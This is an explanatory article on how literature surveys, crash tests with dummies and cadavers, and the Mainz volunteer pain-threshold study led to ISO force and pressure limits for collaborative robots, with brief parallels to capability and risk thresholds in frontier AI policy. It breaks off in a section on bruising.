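# How pain experiments set force limits for collaborative robots, and what AI risk thresholds can borrow

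## Collaborative robots, harm limits and AI thresholds: the basic ideas

A collaborative robot is an industrial robot, usually a jointed arm, used where people may share its space and touch it. Most industrial robots work behind fences. Without a fence, someone has to decide how hard the arm may press on or strike a person. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published such limits, and many of them go back to experiments in which volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt. Developers and regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now face a similar decision about how capable, or how risky, a system may become before it needs stronger safeguards. The two fields differ a great deal, but in both, a limit rests partly on measurement and partly on a decision about how much harm to accept.

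### Taking away the fence

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which engineers usually cite as ISO/TS 15066, gives the reason for removing the fences around robots in its introduction. Traditional practice keeps operators out of the robot's area while the robot is active, so firms often cannot automate a job that needs a person to step in partway through. Sharing the space makes it possible to automate such jobs, but the motors stay powered while someone works within reach. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that careful path planning does not rule out contact, because people move in ways that nobody planned for.

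Manufacturers give robots for this market light structures, rounded edges and extra sensors, but these features don't guarantee that a robot is safe to work beside. ISO now avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" for this reason. In its current standard for industrial robot applications, *Robotics* (ISO 10218-2, 2025), only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the workpiece, the program and the surrounding machinery. Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots said in a talk covered by Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016) that a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife still needs a guard. Even a robot that can lift only 3 kilograms may work in a very dangerous application, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The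 2025 standard also assumes that the people nearby are working adults, and it excludes places open to the public.

ISO listed four methods of collaborative operation in 2016. With a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. With hand guiding, the person leads the arm. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the gap between robot and person, and the robot slows or stops before the gap falls below the protective separation distance, which is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part. With power and force limiting, the robot may keep moving near a person and even touch them, provided that force and pressure stay below set limits. Zanella and colleagues note that this is the only one of the four methods that accounts for physical contact. Engineers who use it need to know how much force and pressure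 a hand or a shoulder can tolerate, while those who rely on stopping or slowing need to know how fast people walk and how quickly the arm can brake.

### Force, pressure, contact and pain

Force is the total push, measured in newtons. One newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. Pressure is force divided by the area it acts on, and the limits for robots give it in newtons per square centimetre. Suppose a thumb pushes on a drawing pin with 10 newtons. The head spreads the force over about one square centimetre, so the thumb feels a harmless 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the point has a hundredth of that area, the pressure on the noticeboard is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre.

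Robots therefore need both a force limit and a pressure limit. A broad padded arm leaning on someone's chest could exceed the force limit while the pressure stayed low, and the corner of a gripper could exceed the pressure limit even with a mild push.

The limits also treat clamping and impact separately, because people can take a much harder push in a brief impact than in a clamp. Clamping contact, which ISO calls quasi-static contact, is slow, sustained pressing or trapping of a body part, like fingers in a closing drawer. Impact contact, which ISO calls transient contact, is a brief blow from which the body part can recoil, like a bumped shoulder in a crowded corridor.

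Zanella and colleagues describe a typical collision as a short blow followed by a slower push, which becomes crushing if the body part cannot move away. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a research paper named after the specification, argues that the specification defines contact in logically conflicting ways, so two careful assessors may classify the same collision differently.

The pain threshold is the lowest force or pressure that a person reports as painful. Someone slowly pressing a thumbnail into a fingertip reaches it when the pressure starts to hurt. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), defines the threshold as this transition from pressure to pain. DGUV's research institute did much of the early work on robot limits. Pain tolerance is higher than the threshold and is the most pain a person will put up with. Both depend on what people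 report because no instrument measures pain directly, and two people under the same probe will often give different answers.

### Technical specifications and full standards

The "TS" in ISO/TS 15066 stands for technical specification. ISO publishes one when a subject is still under technical development, or when its members cannot yet agree on a full International Standard. Engineers can use the document at once, and ISO collects their feedback with the aim of publishing a full standard later. Nelson Shea told her audience in 2016 that such a document was "not quite ready for primetime", though it does contain requirements and represents the technical consensus of its committee. Technical specifications come up for review every three years and full standards every five, according to *About ISO Documents*, a guide from another ISO committee, ISO/TC 204. ISO/TS 15066 came with a warning that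 its values for power and force limiting would probably change.

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into the full standard, ISO 10218-2. The move matters mainly because governments attach legal consequences to full standards. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of the European version, describes these consequences. National standards bodies across Europe must adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting standards by March 2027. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows the binding clauses is presumed to conform to the matching parts of EU machinery law. Following the standard remains voluntary, and manufacturers may show conformity in other ways.

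In both 2016 and 2025, ISO published the contact limits in an annex marked "informative". ISO uses that word for guidance, so the limits are less binding than the standard's requirements.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI policy has no unit comparable to the newton, and it uses more than one kind of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds that people often confuse.

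A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide in advance that a model able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards before release. Most of the company frameworks that Koessler and colleagues discuss use capability thresholds.

A risk threshold is a level of risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity is unacceptable. In US aviation guidance, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a threshold under which the chance of criminals using a system to cause a certain sum of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points, but they don't specify the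 sum or the number of points.

Capability is easier to measure than risk and serves as a proxy for it. The proxy is imperfect because a dangerous ability may lead to little harm if few malicious people can access the model, or if society has prepared its defences. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle but judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend defining a risk threshold, using it to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

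Robot engineers do something similar when they program a maximum speed to prevent pain. The parallel is only partial, because a force limit doesn't include a probability. It concerns what happens once the robot touches someone, and a separate risk assessment covers how often that will happen.

### Four steps from a harm to a limit

Setting any harm limit takes four steps: choosing a harm endpoint, measuring the exposure that produces it, converting the result into something the machine's maker can control, and testing the finished system. Every step involves both measurement and choice, but readers can't tell from the single final number which parts were measured and which were chosen.

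**Choosing the endpoint.** A harm endpoint is the effect on people that a limit should prevent, such as the onset of pain, a bruise or a fracture. DGUV uses two, the pain threshold and the onset of injury (swelling or a minor bruise). Which one applies depends on the collision risk in the particular workplace. Researchers can measure roughly what force produces each effect, but measurements can't determine which effect a worker should have to tolerate.

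A draft report on machinery in general, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), shows how much hangs on this. For brief blows the draft gives a limit of 44 newtons where contact must stay below pain however often it happens. It gives 120 newtons where the same person meets the contact at most once a day, and there it accepts pain and some risk of minor bruising. The experiments behind the two figures may be equally good. The limit nearly triples because the drafters chose to tolerate more. (ISO sent the draft back to committee, and it was still unpublished in February 2026.)

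The endpoint for an AI threshold might be deaths, economic damage, or an event such as a successful cyberattack. Whoever sets the acceptable level must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make those decisions. That seems right, since most of the people at risk are not the company's customers.

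**Measuring the exposure.** To measure pain thresholds, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the force at which each person reported pain. Thresholds vary from person to person, so someone must choose which point in the range to use as a limit. A limit set at the 75th percentile would be above the pain threshold of three quarters of the volunteers. The results also depend on who takes part and the shape of the probe, both of which the experimenters choose.

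The closest equivalent in AI is the uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. The trial can measure the difference in performance, but people still have to choose how large a difference is too large. That choice is harder than it is with pain, because more would have to happen after success at a laboratory or computer task before anyone was harmed.

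A robot's maker can control its speed, weight and shape, but can't directly set how much pain it causes. Zanella and colleagues reconstruct how ISO converts a pain limit into a speed limit. They model the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents soft tissue. They calculate how much energy the spring can store before the force reaches the pain limit, and from that the highest speed at which the robot may hit the body part. The model uses effective mass, which is the mass that takes part in a collision in a given direction. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but ISO counts it as 2 because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it.

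Engineers can measure masses and the stiffness of tissue, but they must choose how simple a model to use and what contact area to assume. Where pressure sets the limit, doubling the assumed area from one square centimetre to two doubles the permitted speed. If engineers misjudge a gripper's shape and overestimate its contact area, the robot could exceed the pressure limit even if the pain measurements behind that limit were careful.

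In AI, the conversion uses a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm and so suggests the capability level at which risk would become unacceptable. No part of the risk model is as well understood as a spring, and the number and skill of the people who would misuse an AI model have to be estimated.

**Testing the finished system.** The calculation may be wrong, or the installed robot may differ from the one in the calculation. The US report on test methods therefore warns that a force-limited robot is not safe "out of the box", according to its abstract in the StandICT.eu standards catalogue. *Testing pressure and force in collaborative robot applications*, from the Belgian research centre Sirris, recommends testing every robot installation. Engineers can let the robot hit or squeeze an instrument instead of a person, and DGUV's institute has built one with human-like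 mechanical properties. The instrument measures force and pressure directly, but someone has to decide where to place it by listing the reasonably foreseeable contacts, including those that follow from misuse. Any contact missing from the list goes untested. Testers of an AI model have the same problem on a larger scale, since they must decide which misuses to attempt, with how much skill, and when to stop trying.

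## Early limits from literature surveys, crash tests and tissue samples

ISO's first limits for robots working next to people were the same for every part of the body. They appeared in *Robots for industrial environments* (2006), which replaced a 1992 standard. The 2006 standard limited the robot's tip speed to 0.25 metres per second, its dynamic power to 80 watts and its static force to 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-kilogram suitcase.

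Accounts of the standard give the same three limits but differ on how they applied. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, say a robot could work with people if it met any one of them. Matthias (2013), in *Status of Standardization*, says the speed limit applied to hand guiding and to speed and position monitoring, and the other two to power and force limiting. Matthias is probably right, because he compares the 2006 and 2011 editions clause by clause and his employer, the robot manufacturer ABB, took part in the ISO working group.

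The three limits have no obvious medical basis. Haddadin and his co-authors, who worked at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), compared them with their own crash tests and concluded that ISO had not derived them from biomechanics, the study of how forces act on the body. They thought ISO wanted robots slow enough for people to dodge and, where dodging was impossible, too weak to pose any risk. The speed limit matches ISO's cap for manual mode, in which a technician moves the robot with a hand-held controller. The 80-watt limit matches a Japanese regulation on the rated power of robot motors. (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2014) later measured how hard motors of about that size push on an operator.) The committee may have borrowed these familiar figures, but the matches don't prove it.

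Power is an odd thing to limit because it equals force multiplied by speed. A motor delivering 80 watts can push with 320 newtons at 0.25 metres per second but with only 40 newtons at 2 metres per second. When a robot is clamping a person and has almost stopped, a power limit hardly restrains the force.

In 2011 ISO removed the numbers for power and force limiting. Engineers had to find their own values through risk assessment, with help from a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, that ISO had not yet published. According to Matthias, robots that relied on the old 80 watts or 150 newtons stopped conforming at the end of 2012. In June 2013 Matthias still listed the new guidance as unavailable. ISO published the specification in 2016, so for about three years it required manufacturers to limit force without giving them a figure.

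### The German insurers' body map

In the meantime, German companies could use recommendations for collaborative workplaces (BGIA, 2009) that DGUV's research institute, then called BGIA, had worked on with the country's statutory accident insurers. The institute published them in October 2009 and revised them in February 2011.

The insurers first defined the worst injury a collision could cause. KANBrief's *Safe workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010) attributes the definition to the accident insurer for the metalworking industry. A collision could strain the skin and the tissue beneath it, but it must not cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other damage to the skeleton. BGIA also capped injuries at AIS 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which has seven grades from none to fatal. These limits still allowed bruises and pain.

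BGIA then divided the body into 15 regions and gave each one a limit for clamping force, impact force and pressure. These are some of them:

| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 175 | 30 |
| Face | 65 | 90 | 20 |
| Front of neck and larynx | 35 | 35 | 10 |
| Chest | 140 | 210 | 45 |
| Belly | 110 | 160 | 35 |
| Hand and fingers | 135 | 180 | 60 |
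| Thigh and knee | 220 | 250 | 80 |

ISO's 150 newtons looks crude next to these values. It exceeds BGIA's clamping limit in nine of the 15 regions and is more than four times the limit for the larynx, but it is stricter than necessary for a thigh.

A robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. BGIA gives the example of a trapped hand, with assumed limits of 135 newtons and 50 newtons per square centimetre. The robot reaches both limits at once when the contact area is 2.7 square centimetres (135 divided by 50). It reaches the force limit first if the area is larger, and the pressure limit first if the area is smaller. A surface of one square centimetre, for example, may push with only 50 newtons.

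Each region also has a compression constant, the force needed to compress it by one millimetre. BGIA assumed that the body deforms in proportion to the force. On that assumption, a hand reaches its clamping limit when compressed by 1.8 millimetres and a belly when compressed by 11. A robot moving at 0.25 metres per second covers 1.8 millimetres in about 7 milliseconds, which leaves very little time to detect a hand and stop.

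BGIA attached conditions to the limits. It wanted a plant physician to confirm that workers were healthy enough for the job, and it wanted special protection, such as goggles, for the eyes and other sense organs. It allowed no sharp edges or sharp points in areas where a collision might happen. It also warned that its measures would not sufficiently protect someone who misused the robot or deliberately provoked a collision.

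BGIA says it set the limits by a literature survey and by analogy with existing limits for closing edges, such as those on powered doors. In *Requirements for hazard analyses referring to mechanical exposure in workplace applications*, Ottersbach and Huelke, who developed the recommendations, describe collecting injury data from publications and databases while a team of manufacturers, users and researchers worked out the contents. They add that the limits "have to be validated" with German medical universities over the following years. In KANBrief, they write that random laboratory tests had already validated the values, but they also list validation as an aim of further research, so the tests were presumably spot checks.

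BGIA called the limits "orientation values" that future research might change. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) agree in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, their report on the Mainz pain experiment, that the recommendations could only be an orientation, because so little was known about what contact with a robot does to the body. Matthias Umbreit, who worked for one of the insurers, reported at the 2013 workshop that the literature study had found no thresholds specific to robots.

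The impact limits look especially weak. BGIA set them at 1 to 1.5 times the clamping limits, depending on the body region. Four years later, Umbreit's slides still listed as unknown how a blow's duration affects the tolerable force and pressure. The 60 values in the full table are closer to an expert group's interpretation of scattered injury data than to the set of measurements they resemble. ISO nevertheless kept some literature-based values in ISO/TS 15066.

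### Driving robots into crash-test dummies

The DLR group tested collisions more directly. At the crash-test centre of ADAC, the German automobile club, Haddadin and colleagues drove a robot arm into a Hybrid III, a standard dummy for frontal car crashes. The arm, DLR's Lightweight Robot III, weighs 14 kilograms, can carry about its own weight and was meant for direct contact with people. It struck the dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second while instruments measured head acceleration, neck forces and chest compression.

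For the head, the group relied mainly on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a measure from the car industry that estimates the risk of severe injury from the head's acceleration:

$$\mathrm{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left[(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration in multiples of gravity (g), and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end times, in seconds, of the part of the collision that gives the highest score. In the version used for these tests, that part can last up to 36 milliseconds. Because of the exponent, the score rises steeply with acceleration. A steady 50 g for 10 milliseconds scores about 177, and 100 g for the same time scores 1,000.

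The exponent also magnifies mistakes. Haddadin and colleagues point out that two pioneering robotics papers from 2004 used acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g. This error multiplies the score by about 300, which can make a harmless impact appear fatal.

With the right units, the lightweight robot looked very safe. Its head, neck and chest scores all fell in the lowest quarter of the range that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, colours green.

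The group then tested three industrial robots from the manufacturer KUKA, which weighed 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms. It used a simplified copy of the dummy's head because certified crash tests are expensive. At 2 metres per second, the estimated chance of a serious injury (AIS 3 or worse) was at most about 0.15% for all three. At its full speed of 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot scored 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance. The group later returned to ADAC's standard equipment to verify its earlier findings, as Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2009) report in *The “DLR Crash Report”*.

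The 2,350-kilogram robot scored about the same as the 235-kilogram one. This goes against intuition, but a model like the one ISO later used, with two masses joined by a spring, explains it. The peak force between robot and head is

$$F_{\max} = v\sqrt{K\,\frac{M_R M_H}{M_R+M_H}}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the collision, $K$ is the stiffness of the contact, and $M_R$ and $M_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the head. As the robot gets heavier, the fraction under the root approaches $M_H$ and the force levels off at $v\sqrt{K M_H}$. A given robot reaches a share $\sqrt{M_R/(M_R+M_H)}$ of that maximum. If the head weighs 4 kilograms, a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, like the lightweight arm in these tests, already reaches 71% of it. At 17 kilograms the share is 90%, and beyond that almost nothing matters except speed and the stiffness of the contact. Being hit at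 2 metres per second by an enormous robot is much like running into a wall at 7 kilometres per hour.

The peak of the blow lasted 6 to 10 milliseconds, which was too short for the robot to react. The group then simulated ideal detection by triggering the reaction from an acceleration sensor in the striking part, but the injury scores were no better because the motors couldn't absorb the arm's energy in time. More flexible joints didn't help with a blow to the head either, but a soft covering did.

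Finally, the group let the lightweight robot hit a volunteer. It struck the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 metres per second and the head at up to 1.5, and the group had programmed it to keep moving after it detected a collision. The volunteer was not injured, and the researchers presented the trial as the "ultimate proof" of a very low injury risk, but a test on one person is weak evidence for that claim. They also did not report how much the blows hurt.

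### Why the car industry's measure fits robots badly

Haddadin and colleagues concluded from the low scores that HIC was the wrong measure, not that robots were harmless. HIC is mainly meant to separate life-threatening injuries from the rest, and car crash tests usually begin at about 10 metres per second, a speed that robots rarely reach. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) make the same point about service robots. None of these exceeded the critical HIC thresholds at the time, so HIC couldn't help a designer decide which ones were likely to hurt somebody.

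The DLR group worried more about broken facial bones. Peak forces in its tests reached thousands of newtons, and it estimated that 660 newtons would break the upper jaw. In its simulations, a heavy robot moving at 0.5 to 1 metre per second could break any of the facial and cranial bones studied except the forehead, which could withstand impacts at up to about 2 metres per second. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) depends on how the whole head accelerates, so it can stay low even when a cheekbone breaks.

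Clamping was much more dangerous, and here the robot's weight did matter. With the head trapped and the robot moving at 2 metres per second, the simulated force on the upper jaw was 1,200 newtons for the lightweight arm and 23,600 for the largest robot. Either force would break the bone. A 2004 report from the United Auto Workers, an American union, had already indicated that most robot injuries involved clamping.

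A light robot can also crush someone slowly. When an arm is almost straight, its joints can produce very large forces along its length. The robot moves slowly in this position, so the head hardly accelerates and HIC is useless. Collision detection works well here, though, unlike in a fast blow. In one calculation for a rigid arm, the upper jaw was at risk when the arm was within a little over 27 centimetres of full extension. Detection set to react at a tenth of the maximum joint torque cut that distance to about 2 centimetres.

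Based on these findings, the DLR group called ISO's limits "unnecessarily restrictive". It estimated that they were too cautious by a factor of more than ten in both force and speed, and that its own worst-case limits were too cautious by a factor of about two. It wanted ISO to distinguish between kinds of contact so that robots could move faster where that was safe.

The call for finer distinctions was sound, but the factor of ten is less convincing, because the 660 newtons that would break an upper jaw are only about four times ISO's 150. More importantly, the group was trying to prevent fractures. It considered 1 metre per second safe for the lightweight robot even when the head was clamped, because the simulated force on the upper jaw, about 600 newtons, would not break the bone. BGIA had a different aim, and its limits for the face are 90 newtons in an impact and 65 in a clamp.

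The DLR group also ran soft-tissue experiments with the lightweight robot and released a video of them with the 2009 paper. Cuts and crushed skin need a different measure from fractures, because a blade and a flat plate can deliver the same energy and do very different damage. The group proposed energy density, which is the contact energy divided by the area that receives it. It thought ISO's 2006 standard was too strict about blunt contact, but that some sharp tools would need limits even lower than the standard's.

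### What cadavers and animals can show

Much of this work relies on experiments with cadavers. Researchers can load a cadaver until a bone breaks, which they can't do to a volunteer, and so learn roughly where severe injury begins. Haddadin and colleagues cite drop tests with cadaver heads. Their source is Dimitrios Kallieris, who advised them on biomechanics and forensics. Impacts below 50 joules usually caused no fracture. Between 50 and 100 joules, equivalent to a fall of 1 to 2 metres, the skull cracked in a simple line or suffered a somewhat worse injury. Complicated fractures appeared from 100 joules, and damage to blood vessels above 200.

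A head that hits something at 2 metres per second has about 10 joules of kinetic energy, far below the range that causes fractures. This supports the claim that a blow from a robot rarely threatens life when the person is free to move.

Even so, the numbers don't agree well. Using the stiffest forehead in the literature, the DLR model predicted a force of 4,400 newtons and a fracture at 10 joules. Other researchers had found fractures at 37 joules, or at 2,000 to 3,000 newtons when the contact area was small. In the spring model, force grows with the square root of energy, so a fivefold difference in energy means about a twofold difference in force. This fits the group's estimate of how cautious its limits were. The group also warned that data from cadavers vary widely and do not apply to children or elderly people.

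Thresholds for milder injuries are even harder to estimate than those for a broken skull, which already differ widely. A bruise forms when blood leaks from damaged vessels, but a cadaver has no heartbeat to push the blood out, and it can't report pain. An animal feels pain but can't tell an experimenter when pressure turned into pain, and its skin, fat and bones differ from a worker's. Researchers have also tended to use very heavy loads in both kinds of experiment, often enough to kill a living person, because they wanted to understand fatal accidents.

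Dividing the force that breaks a bone by a safety factor would give a more cautious limit, but the factor is hard to choose. Bones, blood vessels and nerves respond to different features of a contact, and there is no reason to expect one ratio to hold for both a padded thigh and a bony shin. Even the much smaller gap between pain and bruising later proved contentious. Fryman and Matthias (2012), in *Safety of Industrial Robots*, accepted that researchers could not study injury thresholds directly and would have to infer them from the medical literature, and they described the biomechanical data as "still very scant".

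### Early experiments on volunteers

Experimenters can study pain directly in people by increasing the pressure gradually and stopping as soon as it hurts. Yamada and colleagues ran such experiments in Japan as early as 1996, pressing a probe against people with an algometer, an instrument for measuring sensitivity to pain. According to Haddadin and colleagues, the work treated pain as a suitable criterion for a safety limit. This was a change of approach, because a limit based on pain can prevent harm well before a bone or blood vessel is in danger.

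Haddadin and colleagues also write that Yamada's team evaluated pain tolerance. If they use the term strictly, a limit based on the result would be less protective than one based on the pain threshold. Robotics researchers have not always distinguished between the two terms.

An algometer presses slowly, so its results apply to clamping. To study impacts, most researchers swung a pendulum at their volunteers. In a study reported in 2011, Povše and colleagues had a robot strike people instead. This was closer to factory conditions because the blow had the speed and effective mass of a moving robot arm.

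None of these studies could supply limits for the whole body. The impact experiments covered only a few places on the body, very few people, or both. A result for the forearm can't simply be applied to the face, since BGIA's clamping limits for the two differ by more than a factor of two. Covering BGIA's 15 body regions for both clamping and impact, with a blunt and an angular surface in each case, would take 60 sets of measurements.

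The number of people matters as much as the number of places. With ten volunteers, the 75th percentile of their pain thresholds depends on the two or three least sensitive people, so replacing one of them could move the limit substantially. A small group also can't reliably show whether men and women differ or whether metalworkers tolerate more than office staff, and a factory would want to know both.

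By 2010 the insurers had decided to measure pain next. Ottersbach and Huelke wrote in KANBrief that pressure pain thresholds would let them define the limits more effectively, and named the University Medical Center in Mainz as a research partner.

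## The Mainz pain experiment

Muttray and colleagues in Mainz first searched the medical literature and found that nobody had measured pressure pain thresholds across the body with one standard method. They took these measurements between July 2011 and October 2014. They wanted to map the clamping forces at which pain begins on the parts of the body where a robot might trap a worker. They also wanted to know whether total force or local pressure causes the pain, whether repeated tests on the same person give the same threshold, and whether pressing up to the pain threshold damages the skin.

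DGUV paid for the study, and its *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* lists DGUV's own institute, which built the algometer, among the research partners. BGHM, the accident insurer for the wood and metal industries, paid the volunteers who came from industry. Both sponsors had a stake in the results, because German accident insurers compensate injured workers and their members are the companies that wanted to use the robots.

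### The volunteers and the 29 points

The team tested 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66, half of them 31 or younger. Forty worked in the metal industry, in jobs such as production, maintenance and storage. The other 60 were students and staff of the university and people they knew.

The ethics committee of the state medical association approved the experiment. Volunteers gave written consent, received payment and had a medical and psychological examination before the first test. They ended each press themselves by pushing a button.

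The researchers chose the 29 points with the insurers and then discussed them with Germany's committee for robot standards. They left out the eyes and the larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because it is especially sensitive, and the feet because workers wear safety shoes. On paired body parts they tested the non-dominant side, which some earlier studies had found more sensitive. The exceptions were four points on the hand, which they tested on both sides, so the 29 points cover 25 different places. BGIA had set its lowest force limits at the larynx, so leaving it out meant the experiment could neither confirm nor correct those limits.

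### One measurement

For a test on the tip of the index finger, the volunteer sits in a test rig with supports that hold the hand still. The team used vacuum mattresses for some body parts, according to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*. The examiner lines up a plunger at a right angle to the skin. The plunger is 14 millimetres square, about the size of a thumbnail, with rounded edges and corners.

The algometer then pushes with a force that rises by 5 newtons every second, or by 2 at the temple, the chewing muscle and the neck muscle. The volunteer has instructions to press the button when the pressure turns into barely noticeable pain. The plunger then withdraws at once, and the algometer records the force. At the fingertip, a typical press lasts about 12 seconds, and hesitating for half a second adds 2.5 newtons to the result.

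Afterwards the volunteer rates the pain from 0 to 20, and the examiner checks the skin. If the volunteer mentions anything odd, such as one edge of the plunger digging in, the examiner repeats the measurement at the end of the day.

Each man went through this 87 times and each woman 84, because the team tested the chest muscle only in men. The team did the presses in three rounds, usually over two days, and never pressed the same point twice in a row.

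In preliminary trials, the first pressure-sensitive film crumpled under the plunger, and volunteers felt the folds as sharp and reported pain too soon. The team designed a new plunger with the film glued on. While the new film was in development, the team ran a pilot study on ten people with a plunger of the same shape but no film. *Measuring mechanical pain* (2015) reports that the pilot's pain ratings suggested people had followed the instructions.

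### How much force hurts

These are the results for some of the points. Peak pressure is the highest local pressure under the plunger when the volunteer pressed the button.

| Body point | Force, median (N) | Force, 10th to 90th percentile (N) | Peak pressure, median (N/cm²) | Peak pressure, 10th to 90th percentile (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 15 | 9–26 | 66 | 34–182 |
| Temple | 22 | 11–34 | 74 | 40–172 |
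| Abdominal muscle | 27 | 14–47 | 84 | 40–335 |
| Breastbone | 35 | 21–58 | 95 | 44–165 |
| Back of hand (non-dominant) | 44 | 26–69 | 141 | 74–279 |
| Thigh muscle | 52 | 23–110 | 125 | 67–404 |
| Index fingertip (non-dominant) | 58 | 35–102 | 185 | 84–341 |

The force at which pain begins varies about as much between people as between body parts. The median threshold was almost four times as high at the fingertip as at the chewing muscle. At the fingertip, the 90th-percentile threshold was about three times the 10th, and volunteers' thresholds ranged from 18 to 148 newtons.

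BGIA's older limits allowed pain, and these figures give an idea of how much. BGIA's pressure limit for the face permits a clamping force of 38 newtons on an area of 1.9 square centimetres, which is about the size of the plunger. At the chewing muscle, 95% of the volunteers were already in pain by 31 newtons.

Women's pain thresholds were about a quarter lower than men's. The gap was widest at the deltoid muscle of the shoulder, where women averaged 27 newtons and men 46. It was narrowest on the back of the dominant hand, where women averaged 43 and men 47. Women had the lower average at all 28 points where the team tested both sexes, though at seven of them, six on the hand and one on the forearm, the difference could be due to chance. Under a single force limit for everyone, more women than men will therefore feel pain.

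Metal workers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers at 27 of the 29 points, by up to 27%, after adjustment for sex. Few of these differences were statistically significant on their own, but Muttray and colleagues considered their consistent direction a strong argument for a real effect. That argument is weaker than it looks because the same 40 metal workers were tested at every point, so a few who were unusually insensitive to pain could have raised the group's average almost everywhere.

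The effect is still plausible. The researchers suggest that very sensitive people avoid metalwork, or that years of small knocks change how workers judge pain. They also cite a Chinese study of 2,517 men, in which manual workers had thresholds 11% and 15% higher at the two places tested. They do not consider the question settled. Age seemed to matter little. Thresholds rose by an estimated 4% per decade, which could also be chance.

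### Would the same person give the same answer again?

Twenty volunteers did three more rounds with the same examiner, usually a week later. Another 20 did theirs with a different examiner. The team compared the sessions with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between people:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

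Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between people, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated results from the same person. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and the researchers counted 0.75 or more as good agreement.

For each person's average force threshold across the body, the ICC was 0.92 with the same examiner and 0.95 with a different one. The ICC was lower for single points, falling to 0.53 at the thigh and the upper arm bone. Between sessions with the same examiner, thresholds rose by 9% in men and 3% in women. Results from different examiners differed by 5% to 7%.

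These errors are small compared with the differences between people. In the group with two examiners, a typical volunteer's average threshold was 42% above or 30% below the group's mean. The team calculated that perfect measurements would have reduced those figures only to 41% and 29%.

### The pressure under the corners

The pressure results are much less certain. The film had 184 sensor cells of about one square millimetre each, but none at the plunger's four corners. Muttray and colleagues had asked for sensors there, which turned out to be technically impossible. They therefore had to estimate the corner pressures in several steps:

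- They smoothed the readings and corrected those from cells on the curved edge, where the force met the film at an angle.
- They extended the trend of the neighbouring cells into each empty corner.
- They scaled all the pressures until the total force on the film, including the estimated corners, matched the force on the algometer.

The last step can greatly magnify errors. If the film and the estimated corners together accounted for only a tenth of the force, the team had to multiply every pressure by ten. The team judged the peak pressures implausible when that share was below 5%, which happened in 310 of 8,420 measurements.

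When a flat plunger sinks into muscle, the tissue stretches across it and pushes back hardest at the edges and corners, so much of the force was concentrated at the corners. Over bone, the pressure peaked where the bone stuck out. Peak pressures were therefore much higher than the average pressure. At the fingertip, 58 newtons spread over 1.9 square centimetres averages about 31 newtons per square centimetre, but the median peak was 185.

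The estimated peaks were also harder to repeat. Averaged across the body, their ICC was 0.76 with the same examiner and 0.82 with a different one, but at the thigh it was only 0.19 with a different examiner. The team considered the pressures good enough to set limits for a group but not to judge an individual. Researchers later disputed the pressure values based on new experiments.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure peaks cause the pain. Some volunteers could point to the place that hurt, and it was where the pressure was highest. Earlier work had also found that very small probes hurt at lower forces. The team also reported a correlation of 0.58 between force and peak pressure (both on a logarithmic scale), but this adds little because the researchers had scaled the pressures to match the force, which alone would make the two rise together. In their journal article, *Pressure pain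 thresholds* (2017), Geissler, Letzel and colleagues conclude only that peaks "could be relevant". They advise caution about the results at the spine, breastbone, forehead and abdomen, where the peaks varied more within the same person.

After hearing the study's interim results, some companies replaced the sharp edges on their robots' tools with rounded ones. This was sensible even if the exact pressures were wrong, because a rounded edge spreads the force over a larger area.

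### Sixteen bruises

DGUV's *Pain threshold map of the human body* states, in describing the preparatory project, that pain thresholds generally lie close to the onset of injury. DGUV began with this view, and the Mainz team could check it because an examiner inspected the skin after every press.

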